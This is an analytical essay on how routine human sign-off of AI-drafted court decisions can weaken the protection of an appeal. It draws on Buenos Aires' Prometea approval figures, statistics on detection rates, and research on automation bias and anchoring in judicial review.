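# Human Judges Reviewing Machine-Issued Decisions: How Routine Approval Can Weaken the Protection of an Appeal

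## What an appeal protects and where a machine can enter

A court's first decision in a case is called a first-instance decision. The losing party can usually appeal, which means asking a higher court or tribunal to review the decision. Courts in several countries have begun to let software draft first-instance decisions, and some senior judges expect software to issue decisions in the smallest cases itself, with a human judge available to review them. But a judge who has approved five hundred sound decisions in a row may stop examining the next one. Wrong decisions could then be upheld even though the losing party still has a formal right of appeal.

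An appeal is seldom a second trial. A legal rule called the standard of review sets how wrong a decision must be before the appeal court may change it. Under many such standards, an appeal judge who thinks the first judge believed the wrong witness may still have to leave the decision alone.

### What an appeal is for

The most obvious purpose of an appeal is to correct mistakes. If a judge overlooks a document or misreads a date, a reviewer can notice and change the outcome. The value of this protection depends on the detection rate, the share of wrong decisions that the reviewer rejects or corrects. In an invented example, a court gets ten decisions in every hundred wrong, and the losing party appeals in all ten cases. An appeal judge who detects eight of the errors leaves two people with a wrong result, while one who detects a single error leaves nine, even though the statute grants the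 same right of appeal in both situations.

Correcting a mistake therefore requires a second judge who examines the case independently. If the appeal judge works from the same incomplete summary of the evidence as the first judge, the second reading will probably repeat the first. Written reasons make the decision easier to check, because the losing party can point to the sentence where the first judge went wrong and the appeal court can follow the steps from evidence to outcome. This check is a little less reliable when software writes the reasons, since it can produce orderly reasons for a wrong result as easily as for a right one.

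Appeals also keep the law consistent, because a higher court's ruling settles a point for the courts below it. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Judiciary* (2026), Sir Geoffrey Vos, the outgoing Master of the Rolls (head of civil justice in England and Wales), contrasted a government office that uses AI to set a pension with the court that hears the complaint about it: "a final judicial decision is your last chance to assert your rights". He thinks final appeals on basic rights and the development of legal principle will still need human judges.

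An appeal can also fail to serve its purpose when no machine is involved. The Los Angeles Times' *AI pilot program in L.A. County courts will help judges craft rulings* (2026) reports that, according to two legal aid groups, courts in Los Angeles County and elsewhere keep no verbatim record of many proceedings, which can limit appeals.

### One claim, three arrangements

In an invented case, Mrs Pell drives her van into a pothole on Mill Lane and claims £600 from the city for the repair. The city answers that its inspector checked Mill Lane two days earlier and found nothing, which would defeat the claim if true. But the city has two Mill Lanes, and the inspector's log is for the other one. The software handling her case misses this and rejects the claim.

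In the first arrangement, Mrs Pell sues in a small claims court, the software drafts a judgment against her, and a judge reads and signs the draft. This is a sign-off, in which a person approves a draft before it takes effect. It is not an appeal, because there is no decision to appeal against until the judge signs. Mrs Pell has not seen the draft and cannot object to it, so the judge will find the mistake only by opening the log.

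Los Angeles is testing this arrangement. Since February 2026, half a dozen civil judges there have had access to Learned Hand, a program that summarises motions and drafts tentative rulings in the judge's own style. Court officials told the Los Angeles Times that the judges must "review and edit the draft before adopting tentative rulings". CalMatters' *California judges are testing a new AI clerk* (2026) reports, from documents CalMatters obtained, that the contract is worth roughly $314,000 and includes a roadmap for tests in criminal, family and probate divisions. Other courts have tried narrower tools. Bug's *Učinkovitost algoritama u pravosuđu pravno i moralno upitna*, a Croatian overview, describes two that produce drafts for judges to finish. Frauke drafts judgments on air passengers' claims for a court in Frankfurt, and a Taiwanese tool produces drafts for drink-driving and fraud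 cases that run from the facts to the conclusion.

In the second arrangement, the court's software issues the judgment itself. The judgment takes effect, and Mrs Pell appeals to a human judge. This helps her in one respect, because the judge now hears from someone who says the decision is wrong and explains why. But she has to notice the mix-up of the two lanes herself and file in time, and the standard of review may stop the judge from reopening a finding about which road the inspector visited. Vos had this arrangement in mind when he first raised the idea of machine decisions in very minor cases. Legal Cheek's *'Robo judges' could make legal rulings, says Master of the Rolls* (2023) quotes his condition: "for there always to be the option of an appeal to a human judge".

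The third arrangement starts outside the courts. The city runs a compensation scheme, its claims software sends Mrs Pell a refusal, and she asks a court to review the decision. The judge may be the first person to look at her file. In many systems, though, the judge will ask whether the city acted lawfully rather than whether she deserved the £600.

News of AI "in the superior court" can concern either the last stage of a case or the first, because the name refers to different kinds of court in different places. The superior court in Buenos Aires is the city's highest court, while a superior court in California is a trial court. sud.ua's *В судах Калифорнии тестируют систему искусственного интеллекта для помощи судьям* describes the one in Los Angeles as the largest first-instance court in the United States, with nearly 600 judges and about 1.2 million new cases a year.

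### What courts allow in late 2026

No known court officially lets software decide contested cases alone, and the systems that come closest all keep a person in the process. Kendla writes in *robot judge science fiction or near future* that China's internet courts generate judgments by machine under human oversight. The American Arbitration Association, a private body, announced an AI arbitrator in December 2025 for small construction disputes decided on documents alone, and a human arbitrator reviews each draft award. Abu Dhabi plans to start using its platform in 2027. Тітаренко's *Феміда на алгоритмах*, a Ukrainian technology report, describes the Abu Dhabi platform inconsistently, in one line as preparing rulings under human supervision and in another as issuing them.

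Some contested disputes on private platforms end without any human decision. Vos (2026), in *The implications of the development of artificial intelligence on the judiciary*, cites eBay, which handles 60 million disputes a year and is said to resolve 90% of them with no human intervention. It is harder to know how individual judges use AI. Law360's *AI Makes My Judgments Better, Justice Birss Says* reports that Lord Justice Birss, the lead judge for AI in England and Wales, is unaware of any judge who uses it to write whole judgments. In the United States, a litigant alleged that a judge had done so and tried to sue. Tom's Hardware's *Judge allegedly outsourced entire ruling to AI and still can't be sued* reports that a federal court held the judge immune. That holding leaves open whether a judge may delegate a ruling.

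The usual counterexample is Estonia's "robot judge", which does not exist. In March 2019 the magazine Wired reported that the Estonian justice ministry had asked the country's chief data officer, Ott Velsberg, to design one for small claims. Later reports described the human judge's role differently. Legal Cheek's *Baltic nation's justice officials call on services of 28-year-old AI whizz* said that the machine would decide claims under €7,000 and the parties could appeal to a human judge. The World Economic Forum's *Estonia is building a 'robot judge' to help clear a legal backlog* (2019) said that a human judge would have the chance to revise the decisions, which could mean an appeal or a sign-off.

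Three years later, the Estonian Ministry of Justice published a correction, *Estonia does not develop AI Judge* (2022), which calls the Wired article misleading and denies that the public sector ever had such a project "or even an ambition" for one. The ministry did plan to automate the order for payment, a quick procedure for money claims that the debtor does not dispute. One department of one courthouse handles the procedure, and about half of Estonia's civil cases pass through that department. Software already generates and sends the documents, and nobody needs to sign them. A debtor who objects takes the case out of the procedure, so even full automation would leave contested claims to judges. Bug still credits Estonia with a semi-automated system for small claims up to €7,000, which seems to combine the real procedure with the ceiling from the 2019 reports.

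### What senior judges propose

The proposals are more serious than the Estonian story. Speaking in Sydney in August 2026, Vos thought it quite likely that people will come to accept, for economic reasons, "machine-enabled resolution of small disputes at first instance". He would require the parties' informed consent. Lord Sales, deputy president of the UK Supreme Court, has said that courts may come to accept automated decisions in low-value civil disputes, especially where the parties agree. *Judge Says AI Could Be Used To Decide Simple Cases* (Janes, 2026) reported that the High Court judge Joanna Smith sees "definitely scope" for AI to decide traffic or parking disputes.

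Much of the push to let machines decide cases comes from the volume of claims. Briggs (2026), in *AI and Civil Justice*, a speech by a serving Supreme Court justice, predicts a "tsunami" of small and medium claims from people who draft them with free chatbots. A chatbot can write a claim in seconds, but a judge needs far longer to read it. Briggs argues that summaries and research tools will not close that gap, so courts will face pressure to automate the decision itself. He guesses that taxpayers would let a robot decide a dispute over a second-hand kettle but would want a human where their home, their liberty or their children are at stake. He calls this a democratic question for the public, not judges, to decide.

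A simple case can still involve a great deal of money. Vos's own examples of nearly mechanical decisions include damages for medical negligence and the valuation of shares in company disputes. A rule that admits machines to simple cases could therefore cover much larger claims than the one in Briggs's kettle example.

Lord Sumption, a retired Supreme Court justice, wants no such rule. He holds that AI should never displace the human role of judging, according to Irish Legal News' *Lord Sumption warns AI should never replace human judges*. Official policy in England and Wales is currently closer to Sumption's view than to Vos's. Legal Cheek's *Judiciary gives AI cautious thumbs-up (but draws line at robot judges)* (2026) reports that the judiciary's position statement of October 2026 bars AI tools from determining the outcome of a case and requires the responsible judge to review, verify and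 approve every AI output used in judicial work. This leaves room for AI to help with drafting, and the safeguard then depends entirely on the judge's review.

### The argument for concern

The case against relying on that review has four premises:

1. The reviewer sees the machine's answer before forming a view of the case.
2. Reviewers who see the answer first tend to follow it.
3. Other people then take the reviewer's approval for independent scrutiny.
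4. The value of an appeal depends on somebody scrutinising the decision.

If all four hold, a legal system can keep every right of appeal it has and still correct few of the machine's errors.

A sign-off process is designed to give the judge a draft before the judge has formed a view. The Los Angeles court's spokesman responds, correctly, that research attorneys and clerks have long drafted for judges. But Nathan Hochman, the county's district attorney, told the Los Angeles Times that a clerk's tentative view already sways a judge who has not yet taken a position, so the comparison is not very reassuring. The order of reading matters less on appeal, because the appeal judge also has the first decision, together with the losing party's arguments against it.

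The argument depends on the empirical claim that reviewers follow what they see. Psychologists call this automation bias when people accept a machine's output without checking it enough, even against available evidence. Judges have reported the tendency from experience or predicted it, which is weaker evidence than an experiment. A Los Angeles judge outside the pilot told reporters that the draft becomes the judge's psychological reference point even if the judge rejects it, according to Infobae's *Jueces de Los Ángeles implementan inteligencia artificial para agilizar fallos* (2026). Vos attributes the tendency to workload, predicting that if a judge is given 1,000 decisions to review, "economic and time pressures will inevitably lead to judicial approval of the machine's recommendations".

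Birss's use of ChatGPT for part of a judgment in 2023 is a counterexample, because he says he already knew the answer and could recognise an acceptable one. That is a good safeguard, but it works only for a judge who has done the thinking first, and a court that adopts drafting software to save time is trying to avoid that work. Judges may also lose the skill of recognising an acceptable answer. Briggs asks how they will maintain their abilities if they mostly review. In a speech reported in Legal Cheek's *AI risks de-skilling the next generation of lawyers, warns Supreme Court justice* (2026), Lord Sales fears that people will gradually lose the ability to tell when the machine is wrong, and warns that the human in the loop could become a rubber stamp.

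A signature looks the same whether the judge spent an hour on the draft or ten seconds, so approval easily passes for scrutiny. A similar problem arose in Italy, where a judge in Oristano left a fragment of a chatbot's reply in a civil ruling and the losing company appealed. UA.News' *Cagliari court upholds ruling with AI dialogue fragment* reports that the appeal court in Cagliari upheld the ruling because traces of a chatbot do not prove that the judge had delegated the decision. That is true, but it is hard to see how a losing party could prove delegation without the judge's own admission. Because a weak review is also hard to prove, its errors can persist on appeal. If the appeal court treats a signed draft as a judge's own finding, the standard of review protects that finding, and the wrong lane in Mrs Pell's case may survive even if the appeal judge never used the software.

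The link between scrutiny and the value of an appeal is the least disputed part of the argument, though people also value appeals for other reasons. Vos says that justice is as much about people's confidence in the system as about precise outcomes, and a hearing may give someone that confidence without changing the result. He also expects machine decisions to become at least as reliable as human ones. If they do, most claimants would benefit and routine approval would do less harm overall. Mrs Pell would not benefit, because her decision is one of the wrong ones and her £600 would still depend on whether anybody opens the log.

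## What a high approval rate shows: Prometea in Buenos Aires

To find out whether its judges still check the machine's drafts, a court might start by counting how many they approve. The best-known count comes from the city of Buenos Aires, where judges reportedly approved all 33 rulings suggested by a program called Prometea, although the figure probably describes something other than judges approving rulings. A 100% approval rate could mean that the drafts were good or that nobody examined them, and 33 rulings are too few to tell which.

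### From case number to draft opinion

Prometea began in 2017 in the office of Juan Corvalán, a deputy attorney general of the city, who developed it with the University of Buenos Aires and the startup ZTZ Tech Group. His office deals with administrative and tax disputes, such as claims for public housing, teachers' claims for classroom expenses and refused taxi licences. The office acts at the third instance, so two courts have normally ruled on a case before it arrives.

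The team first trained the program on more than 2,400 judgments and 1,400 of the office's earlier opinions, grouped by topic and subtopic (Corvalán, *Prometea*, 2020). People who knew the documents then refined the keywords the program uses to distinguish the groups, such as claims that a court granted and claims that it refused.

When a new case comes in, a lawyer types or speaks its number. The program searches more than 300,000 documents for the lower courts' rulings in that case and compares them with its own database. If it finds earlier cases that match, it proposes the same outcome. Corvalán says this all takes under 20 seconds.

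The proposal rests on the assumption that the new case has the same facts as the old ones, which would be false for Mrs Pell's claim. Her file, in which an inspector found nothing on Mill Lane, would look just like earlier files in which the city rightly won, and the match would not show that the inspector was on the other Mill Lane.

According to Corvalán and Palumbo in *Inteligencia artificial y trabajo*, the program then takes the user through a series of questions and uses the answers to complete a *dictamen*, the prosecutor's written opinion on the case. According to a case study by Apolitical, a network for public servants, the draft appears on screen and a prosecutor edits and completes it and makes the decision. The time savings are large if the office's own numbers are right. Corvalán reports that 1,000 opinions in housing cases took 45 days with Prometea and would have taken up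 to 174 days without it.

The opinion then goes to a court. Because the office works at the third instance, that court is almost certainly the Superior Tribunal of Justice, the city's highest court. A report by MPF CABA, the city's prosecution service, has a chapter on the service's work there. The tribunal issues its own ruling rather than issuing the prosecutor's document. *Tribunal Superior de Justicia* (Gobierno de la Ciudad de Buenos Aires, 2025) lists the final judgment among the forms the tribunal's rulings take.

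Prometea therefore does not exactly match any of the three arrangements in Mrs Pell's case. The prosecutor's edit resembles a sign-off, but the approved document is only a recommendation. The judges who receive it still have to give their own judgment.

### The source of the 33 approvals

The figure seems to come from a 2018 press article. The surviving copy is AmCham Chile's *This AI Startup Generates Legal Papers Without Lawyers, and Suggests a Ruling* (2018), which the American chamber of commerce in Chile posted on 30 October. The article reports that "judges have approved 33 of its 33 suggested rulings" and that the office was using Prometea in at least 84 pending cases. Corvalán's *La primera inteligencia artificial predictiva al servicio de la Justicia* (2017) had publicised the program a year before, so an earlier source for the figure may exist.

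The article explains the approvals by saying that in Argentina, district attorneys write the decisions and the presiding judge either approves the text or rejects it and writes another. That doesn't fit the office's own account, in which the output is an opinion. If judges were involved in the 33 approvals, the court probably decided 33 cases the way the opinions recommended. In the same article, Ezequiel González, an Oxford professor who hosted a demonstration of the program, asked, "Is a machine deciding instead of a judge?" On this reading, the answer for the 33 cases would be no, at least formally.

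In Apolitical's version, prosecutors approved the 33 drafts and put them forward. This fits the office's procedure better, but Apolitical says it wrote the case study with help from AI, so the change from judges to prosecutors could be a correction or a guess. If it is a correction, the figure is even less impressive, because the office was approving its own program's output.

Later accounts have copied the count without updating it. Best Practice AI, a catalogue of case studies, repeats the article's sentence. The Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's *Argentina*, which describes Argentine rules as of August 2025, still gives 33 approvals and 84 pending cases, and omits who approved them. But CIPPEC (2026), an Argentine think tank, reports that the office used Prometea in 658 cases between 2017 and 2020, of which the 33 would be about a twentieth.

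So the evidence points to a court agreeing with a prosecutor's opinion, not adopting a machine's ruling. This matters for the argument about routine approval because judges can agree with an opinion after reading the whole file and reaching the same answer themselves. If the court copied the opinion's reasoning into its judgment, Prometea would have supplied the reasons of the city's highest court, but none of these accounts reports such copying.

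### How much 33 cases can prove

Even if the 33 approvals were what the article claims, they would be weak evidence of how often the judges reject Prometea's drafts.

Imagine that over many years the judges would reject 5% of them. The chance that any one draft gets through is 0.95, and the chance that 33 in a row get through is 0.95 multiplied by itself 33 times, or about 18%. A perfect score would be mildly lucky but not surprising. By a common convention, a rejection rate stops being compatible with the evidence when it would produce that evidence less than 5% of the time. If *r* is the true rejection rate, the limit is where

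(1 − *r*)³³ = 0.05

which gives *r* ≈ 0.087. A true rejection rate of up to about 9% is therefore compatible with 33 approvals out of 33. Pushing the limit down to 1% would take about 300 approvals in a row.

The calculation treats the cases as independent, which overstates how much the approvals show. Prometea works best on groups of nearly identical cases. Once the court has settled a point about housing benefits, the next ten files that raise it will probably go the same way, so ten approvals provide little more information than one.

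A test on traffic accidents shows how a run of similar cases can make a program look more accurate than it is. In August 2019 Prometea started work in a civil court in Buenos Aires Province, where it had to predict whether something had broken the causal link between an accident and the damage, which would defeat the claim. Corvalán reports that the program went through 18 randomly chosen cases in four minutes. It correctly referred two to a person because they were not about traffic accidents. Of its predictions in the other 16, 15 were correct. All 15 were that the link was intact, which is the usual outcome in the Province (70.9% of the files that Corvalán's team surveyed there). A program that always predicted an intact link would have been right in at least 15 of the 16 cases.

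The tribunal's agreement is also a weak test of software that copies the tribunal's earlier decisions. If the tribunal has been deciding a certain kind of housing claim wrongly for years, Prometea will recommend the same wrong outcome, the tribunal will approve it, and the error will add to the approval count.

Prometea's accuracy figures raise a further doubt about the 33 straight approvals. Corvalán claims a 96% success rate, which Apolitical describes as agreement with a human expert in the office's own tests, while CIPPEC gives 90%. If 90% of drafts were right and the reviewers caught every wrong one, the chance of 33 approvals in a row would be only about 3%. At 96%, it would be 26%. The 90% figure is hard to reconcile with the 33 approvals unless the cases were easier than average or reviewers approved a few mistakes. The cases may well have been easier, since an office testing new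 software has good reason to start with simple files.

### Two courts with the same approval rate

A larger sample would fix the problem of chance. It would not reveal how carefully anyone checked, because an approval rate mixes two quantities: how good the drafts are and how good the reviewer is at spotting bad ones. The relation is

approval rate = (1 − *e*)(1 − *f*) + *e*(1 − *d*)

Here *e* is the share of the machine's decisions that are wrong, *d* is the detection rate, and *f* is the share of right decisions that the reviewer rejects. The first part of the sum counts the right decisions that the reviewer approves, and the second counts the wrong ones that the reviewer approves.

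Two hypothetical courts each review 1,000 machine-issued decisions, and neither ever rejects a correct one, so *f* = 0. In the careful court, 2% of the decisions are wrong and the judges detect all 20. In the hurried court, 10% are wrong and the judges detect a fifth of them, which is also 20. Both courts therefore reject 20 decisions and approve 980, but the hurried court approves 80 wrong decisions and the careful court approves none.

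Both courts can truthfully announce an approval rate of 98%. When *f* is zero the formula shrinks to 1 − *e* × *d*, so the rate reveals the product of the two quantities and neither one separately. Many other pairs give the same result:

| Share of decisions that are wrong | Detection rate | Approved out of 1,000 | Errors that stand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 100% | 980 | 0 |
| 4% | 50% | 980 | 20 |
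| 10% | 20% | 980 | 80 |
| 50% | 4% | 980 | 480 |

A court could even have a 98% approval rate with software that made no errors, if its judges mistakenly rejected 2% of the drafts. For the same reason, a falling approval rate isn't always good news. The judges may be catching more errors, the software may have got worse, or the judges may be wrongly rejecting more drafts.

The formula also shows that the Prometea count is weak evidence of accuracy. Thirty-three approvals are compatible with a rejection rate of up to 8.7%. If the reviewers detect only one error in five, as in the hurried court, the machine could be wrong in up to about 43% of cases. Nobody suggests that Prometea was that bad, but the count cannot rule it out.

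Courts in Río Negro, a province in southern Argentina, have far more machine-drafted rulings. The Oxford Institute reports that software there had generated nearly 6,000 rulings in tax foreclosure cases by September 2023, with judges responsible for the legal reasoning. If the judges had approved every one, the sample would be large enough to show that rejections are very rare. It would not show whether this is because the software makes few mistakes or because the judges find few.

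### Comparing with human judges and other officials

Appeal courts leave many human judgments in place, and few people take that alone as proof that appeal judges have stopped reading. Defenders of a high approval rate can fairly draw this comparison in principle, but the two rates count different things.

Suppose human judges decide 1,000 cases, the losing parties appeal 100 of them, and the appeal court overturns 20. The appeal court's affirmance rate, the share of appealed decisions that it upholds, is 80%, but 98% of the original decisions still stand. A judge who signs off on machine drafts sees all 1,000 cases, including those that no party would contest, so the judge's approval rate should be compared with the 98%. Comparing a 98% approval rate with the 80% affirmance rate would make the signing judge seem ten times as lenient as the appeal court, rejecting 2% of decisions rather than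 20%, even though both left 980 decisions in place.

An appeal court that affirms a decision also doesn't necessarily agree with it, because the standard of review can require the court to uphold a finding it doubts. No such standard requires a judge to approve a draft that he or she doubts.

The most useful baseline for Prometea would be how often the same tribunal followed the office's opinions when people wrote them. If it did so 95% of the time, it would have about an 18% chance of following 33 opinions in a row without any software involved, and we could learn almost nothing about Prometea from that run. The accounts from AmCham Chile, Apolitical and the Oxford Institute all give the count without this baseline.

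Government agencies that use algorithms can instead count overrides, the cases in which an official changes the machine's result. Where officials can only accept or change a result, the override rate is 100% minus the approval rate, so it is no more direct a measure of human control. The careful court and the hurried court both override 2% of the time. A low override rate, like a high approval rate, is a reason to look more closely, but neither proves that a reviewer is rubber-stamping.

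Prometea's own override rate cannot be calculated. Apolitical and the Oxford Institute both report that prosecutors must review whatever the program produces but need not record that they used it. Without a record of use, nobody can say how many drafts there were or how many had their result changed on review.

### Evidence that would tell the courts apart

Telling the careful court from the hurried one requires estimating either the system's error rate or the share of its errors that reviewers catch, using evidence other than the reviewers' own approvals.

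An auditor can measure the detection rate by adding 50 drafts known to be wrong to the ordinary pile and counting how many the judges reject. The auditor intercepts any approved drafts before they reach a party. The judges should reject all 50 in the careful court and about ten in the hurried one. The test works only if the planted mistakes resemble real ones. An absurd damages award is easy to catch, so catching one would show little about whether the judges would notice a log for the wrong Mill Lane.

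The other method is to estimate the error rate by having another judge decide a sample of the approved cases without seeing the draft. A sample of 100 should contain about eight errors in the hurried court, where 80 of the 980 approved decisions are wrong, and none in the careful court. Real judges disagree on hard cases even when nobody has made a mistake, so an audit would have to compare the disagreement it finds with how often two judges disagree on cases decided without a machine.

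Records of the review itself are weaker evidence but much easier to collect. A court could record how long each draft was open, whether the judge opened the underlying documents, and whether the edits changed the outcome or only the wording. If a judge approved Mrs Pell's draft without opening the inspector's log, the record would show that the judge had not made the check that mattered. The court still couldn't tell from the record whether a judge who opened the log had read it properly.

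The only evidence about review in the 2018 article is the office's statement that proofreaders rarely find errors in Prometea's documents. Both invented courts could say the same. Corvalán also credits the program with cutting typing errors by 99%, which is plausible for software that fills in names and dates. But proofreaders look for typing errors, and a claimant can still lose a home because of an opinion without any.

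### ChatGPT since 2024

The office has been moving away from Prometea. Since May 2024 it has used ChatGPT in some public employees' claims over pay. Mendizabal reports in *Courts in Buenos Aires are using ChatGPT to draft rulings* that staff upload the case documents, and ChatGPT suggests a category from a catalogue of templates and drafts a decision. Corvalán told her that he and his colleagues "have become editors". The office's own studies found that drafting time fell from an hour to about ten minutes.

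The headline repeats the confusion of 2018, since the people using ChatGPT work for the prosecution service, not a court. Mendizabal's report counted 20 documents in 2024, and CIPPEC still gave the same number in April 2026. Neither gives an approval rate. Even if reviewers had approved all 20, that result would be compatible with a true rejection rate of up to 14%.

Cohen (2024), in *ChatGPT enters Buenos Aires courts in legal tech push*, attributes the change to the work of training Prometea separately for each category of case. The office still used Prometea for sensitive cases about gender and domestic violence.

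Replacing Prometea with ChatGPT changes what the editor has to check. Corvalán maintains that every step Prometea takes is traceable, so a lawyer who doubts a draft should be able to find the earlier cases behind it and see whether they match. CIPPEC considers generative tools more versatile but harder to control for accuracy, traceability and consistency. ChatGPT can also put a fact into a draft that isn't in the file, and an editor can catch this only by comparing the draft with the documents. The hour a lawyer used to spend writing the opinion presumably included some time reading the case, but it isn't clear that the ten minutes include this comparison.

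New rules may come first in neighbouring Buenos Aires Province, whose courts are separate from the city's. In 2026, the province's Supreme Court published a draft regulation on AI for consultation. *Buenos Aires Supreme Court Promotes AI Use Rules in Courts*, a summary by the law firm Marval, reports that the draft forbids using AI to replace a judge's decision, assess evidence or generate the legal reasoning behind a judgment. High-risk systems would need prior authorisation, continuous human oversight, regular audits, an entry in a public register and a way to challenge their outputs. The consultation closed on 7 August, and the draft is not binding until the court adopts a final version.

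Even a final version would not cover the city's prosecutors. It would give courts in the Province some of the records that are missing in Prometea's case, because the draft requires users to report any error they identify. But these reports would leave out the errors that judges miss. The judges in both invented courts identify 20 errors, so each court would file 20 reports. The auditors would find the 80 wrong decisions in the hurried court only if they looked at cases that the judges had approved.

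## Why reviewers follow a machine's decision

Without such an audit, the best guide to what a judge will do with a wrong draft is research on how people use automated advice. Four mechanisms could lead the judge to approve it: trust in software that is usually right, the influence of the first answer the judge reads, lack of time, and gradual loss of the skill needed to check the draft. Laboratory evidence for the first two is fairly good. But judges in real courts have often disregarded software, and any explanation of routine approval has to account for that too.

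### Automation bias

*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) uses the term automation bias only for excessive and unjustified trust, so a judge who sensibly checks a sound draft and signs it does not show the bias. Mrs Pell's judge would show it by signing a draft that the inspector's log contradicts.

Much of the early research concerned cockpit automation. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000), in *Accountability and automation bias*, distinguished errors of omission, in which a person misses a problem because the machine did not flag it, from errors of commission, in which a person follows the machine despite better information to the contrary. Mrs Pell's judge would make an error of omission by never opening the log because nothing in the draft raises doubt about it. The judge would make an error of commission by opening the log, seeing that the inspector visited the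 other Mill Lane and assuming the software must have allowed for that.

Participants made fewer such errors when Skitka and her colleagues held them accountable for their accuracy or overall performance. This is somewhat reassuring for courts, since a judge signs the judgment, and Legal Cheek reports that the position statement for England and Wales keeps the judge "fully accountable". It is less so if nobody ever asks the judge to explain an approval.

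Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the research in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* and concluded that experts as well as novices show automation bias, and that training or instructions do not prevent it. They also found that people monitor automation less well when other tasks compete for their attention, as they do for most judges during a working day. Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2012), in *Automation bias*, pooled studies of software that advises clinicians and estimated that wrong advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26%, which is a substantial effect but far short of clinicians following the software blindly.

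In his speech of November 2026, Lord Sales based his warning about the rubber stamp on the software being good: people accept its answers because they are usually right, so the danger grows as the software improves. A judge who checks carefully will find a mistake most mornings if one draft in ten is wrong, but may work for weeks without finding any if the rate is one in 500. Each fruitless check makes the next one feel less necessary. Conversely, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) found in *Algorithm aversion* that people lose confidence in an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, even when it still outperforms a human forecaster.

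Vos makes a similar point about China, where judges are still involved in criminal sentencing but use software that advises them. He wonders how much time they will spend checking the software's advice as their confidence in it grows.

Automation bias is hard to prove in a particular decision because, as Laux and Ruschemeier point out, proof requires knowing what an unbiased reviewer would have decided, and for many decisions nobody can say. They add that technical, psychological and social causes interact, so even a reviewer who plainly followed a wrong draft may have done so out of fatigue or office habit. Experimenters avoid part of the problem by planting errors themselves, so they know which drafts are wrong.

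Not all experiments find that people follow a machine more readily than a human. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands, with 605, 904 and 1,345 participants, the last group being civil servants. Participants made a decision with the help of a prediction, which they were told came from either an algorithm or a human expert. Other information in the file gave them reason to doubt the prediction. If people trusted machines too much, they should have followed the algorithm more often than the expert, but they did not do so in any of the three experiments.

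This is good evidence against the idea that officials give special weight to a computer's advice. It is weaker evidence that they check what they receive, because the comparison was with human advice, which they may also follow too readily. If a judge would sign a clerk's mistaken draft as quickly as a computer's, the judge shows no automation bias on this test, but Mrs Pell still loses her £600. Software could also make the same degree of trust more harmful by producing far more drafts than clerks can.

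The second Dutch experiment found a different bias. Participants followed advice more readily when it matched a stereotype about a group, whether the advice came from an algorithm or an expert. The civil servants did not show this pattern. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that they were more alert because of a recent scandal, in which Dutch authorities had relied partly on a discriminatory algorithm to police childcare benefits. If so, a public failure can make officials more alert, but only after it has harmed people, and the effect may fade.

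### The first answer a judge sees

A judge's decision can move towards a draft even when the judge distrusts it. Psychologists call this effect anchoring, in which a person's estimate moves towards a figure they have just seen, even an irrelevant one.

Englich, Mussweiler and Strack (2006), in *Playing Dice With Criminal Sentences*, tested whether an arbitrary number affects the sentences German legal professionals give. In one of their three studies, about fifty participants read a shoplifting case and then threw dice to determine the prosecutor's sentencing demand in months. The researchers had loaded the dice to total either three or nine. Participants who threw a three gave an average sentence of about five months, and those who threw a nine gave about eight, even though all of them knew the number came from dice. Experience in criminal law did not reduce the effect.

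The researchers think an anchor changes which arguments come to mind. After a high demand, participants found incriminating arguments more easily. Similarly, a judge who reads a draft rejecting Mrs Pell's claim could start with the idea that the city inspected the road, look in the file for an inspection, find one and stop there. The same judge, starting from her photograph of the pothole, might have wondered how an inspector could have missed it.

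Dame Victoria Sharp, who was president of the King's Bench Division of the High Court in London, described this risk in a lecture, *Without Fear or Favour* (2026). According to Rozenberg's *Intelligence v Independence*, she was less worried about crude mistakes than about "an attractive formulation which subtly narrows the judge's own analysis". She also warned of hidden dependencies that shape an answer before the judge has fully reasoned towards it. A well-written paragraph about the inspection that never addresses which road it concerned gives the judge nothing to notice, whereas a crude mistake would.

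A draft judgment usually gives a conclusion with reasons, rather than just a number as dice do. Agudo, Liberal, Arrese and Matute (2024) studied a situation closer to this in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*. In two experiments, participants judged whether a series of defendants were guilty, with support from what they believed was an AI system. Some saw its verdict before giving their own and others saw it afterwards. The system's incorrect verdicts made participants less accurate, particularly when they saw the verdict first.

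Agudo and her colleagues changed only the order, so the result is directly relevant to sign-off, where the judge normally reads the draft before forming a view. It also suggests that people who have already reached a conclusion are more inclined to defend it against the machine's. The study has considerable limits, because the participants were not judges deciding real cases, they worked from short descriptions, and a wrong verdict had no consequences for anybody. A judge with a full file has more chances to notice a conflict, but the file's length also makes a conflict easier to overlook.

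On appeal, the losing party's arguments give the judge reasons to depart from the first answer. The German experiments suggest that these arguments may help, since the anchor worked by making one side's arguments easier to recall. The experiments did not test how much opposing arguments would reduce the anchor's effect.

### Two minutes and twenty-four seconds

Vos does not specify how long the judge in the example has to review the 1,000 decisions. If the judge has to finish them in a 40-hour week, that allows 2.4 minutes for each decision, with no time for hearings or breaks.

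Suppose that a proper check of a small claim takes 20 minutes. The judge could check 120 of the 1,000 decisions and would have to sign the other 880 unread. If 50 decisions are wrong and the judge picks the 120 at random, he or she will catch about six of the errors, or 12%, even with no automation bias and no missed mistakes in the cases examined.

The alternative is to glance at all 1,000. Two minutes are enough to catch some mistakes. In Business Standard's *AI can do boring work, decisions must belong to judges*, former Chief Justice of India D. Y. Chandrachud estimates that a reader can catch a citation to a non-existent case in 30 seconds, but he warns that a real judgment with an invented paragraph "will pass every casual check". He gives the example of a tribunal whose orders attributed fabricated passages to genuine Supreme Court judgments. To catch that, someone has to open the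 judgment and look for the passage. The mistake about Mill Lane is similar, because the road name in the draft is correct and a reviewer has to check the log to see that the log belongs to a different road.

Court managers could give the judge more time, but then the software would save less. Vos argues that AI will be able to assist judges much faster than they can check its output. In another talk, *Speech by the Master of the Rolls*, given to a LawtechUK audience, he went further, saying that once machines are far more capable than people, checking all of their recommendations may take too long and cost too much. A court that buys the software to clear a backlog will therefore have a financial reason to shorten the checks. A weekly target of 1,000 cases has much the same effect as ordering a judge to rubber-stamp decisions.

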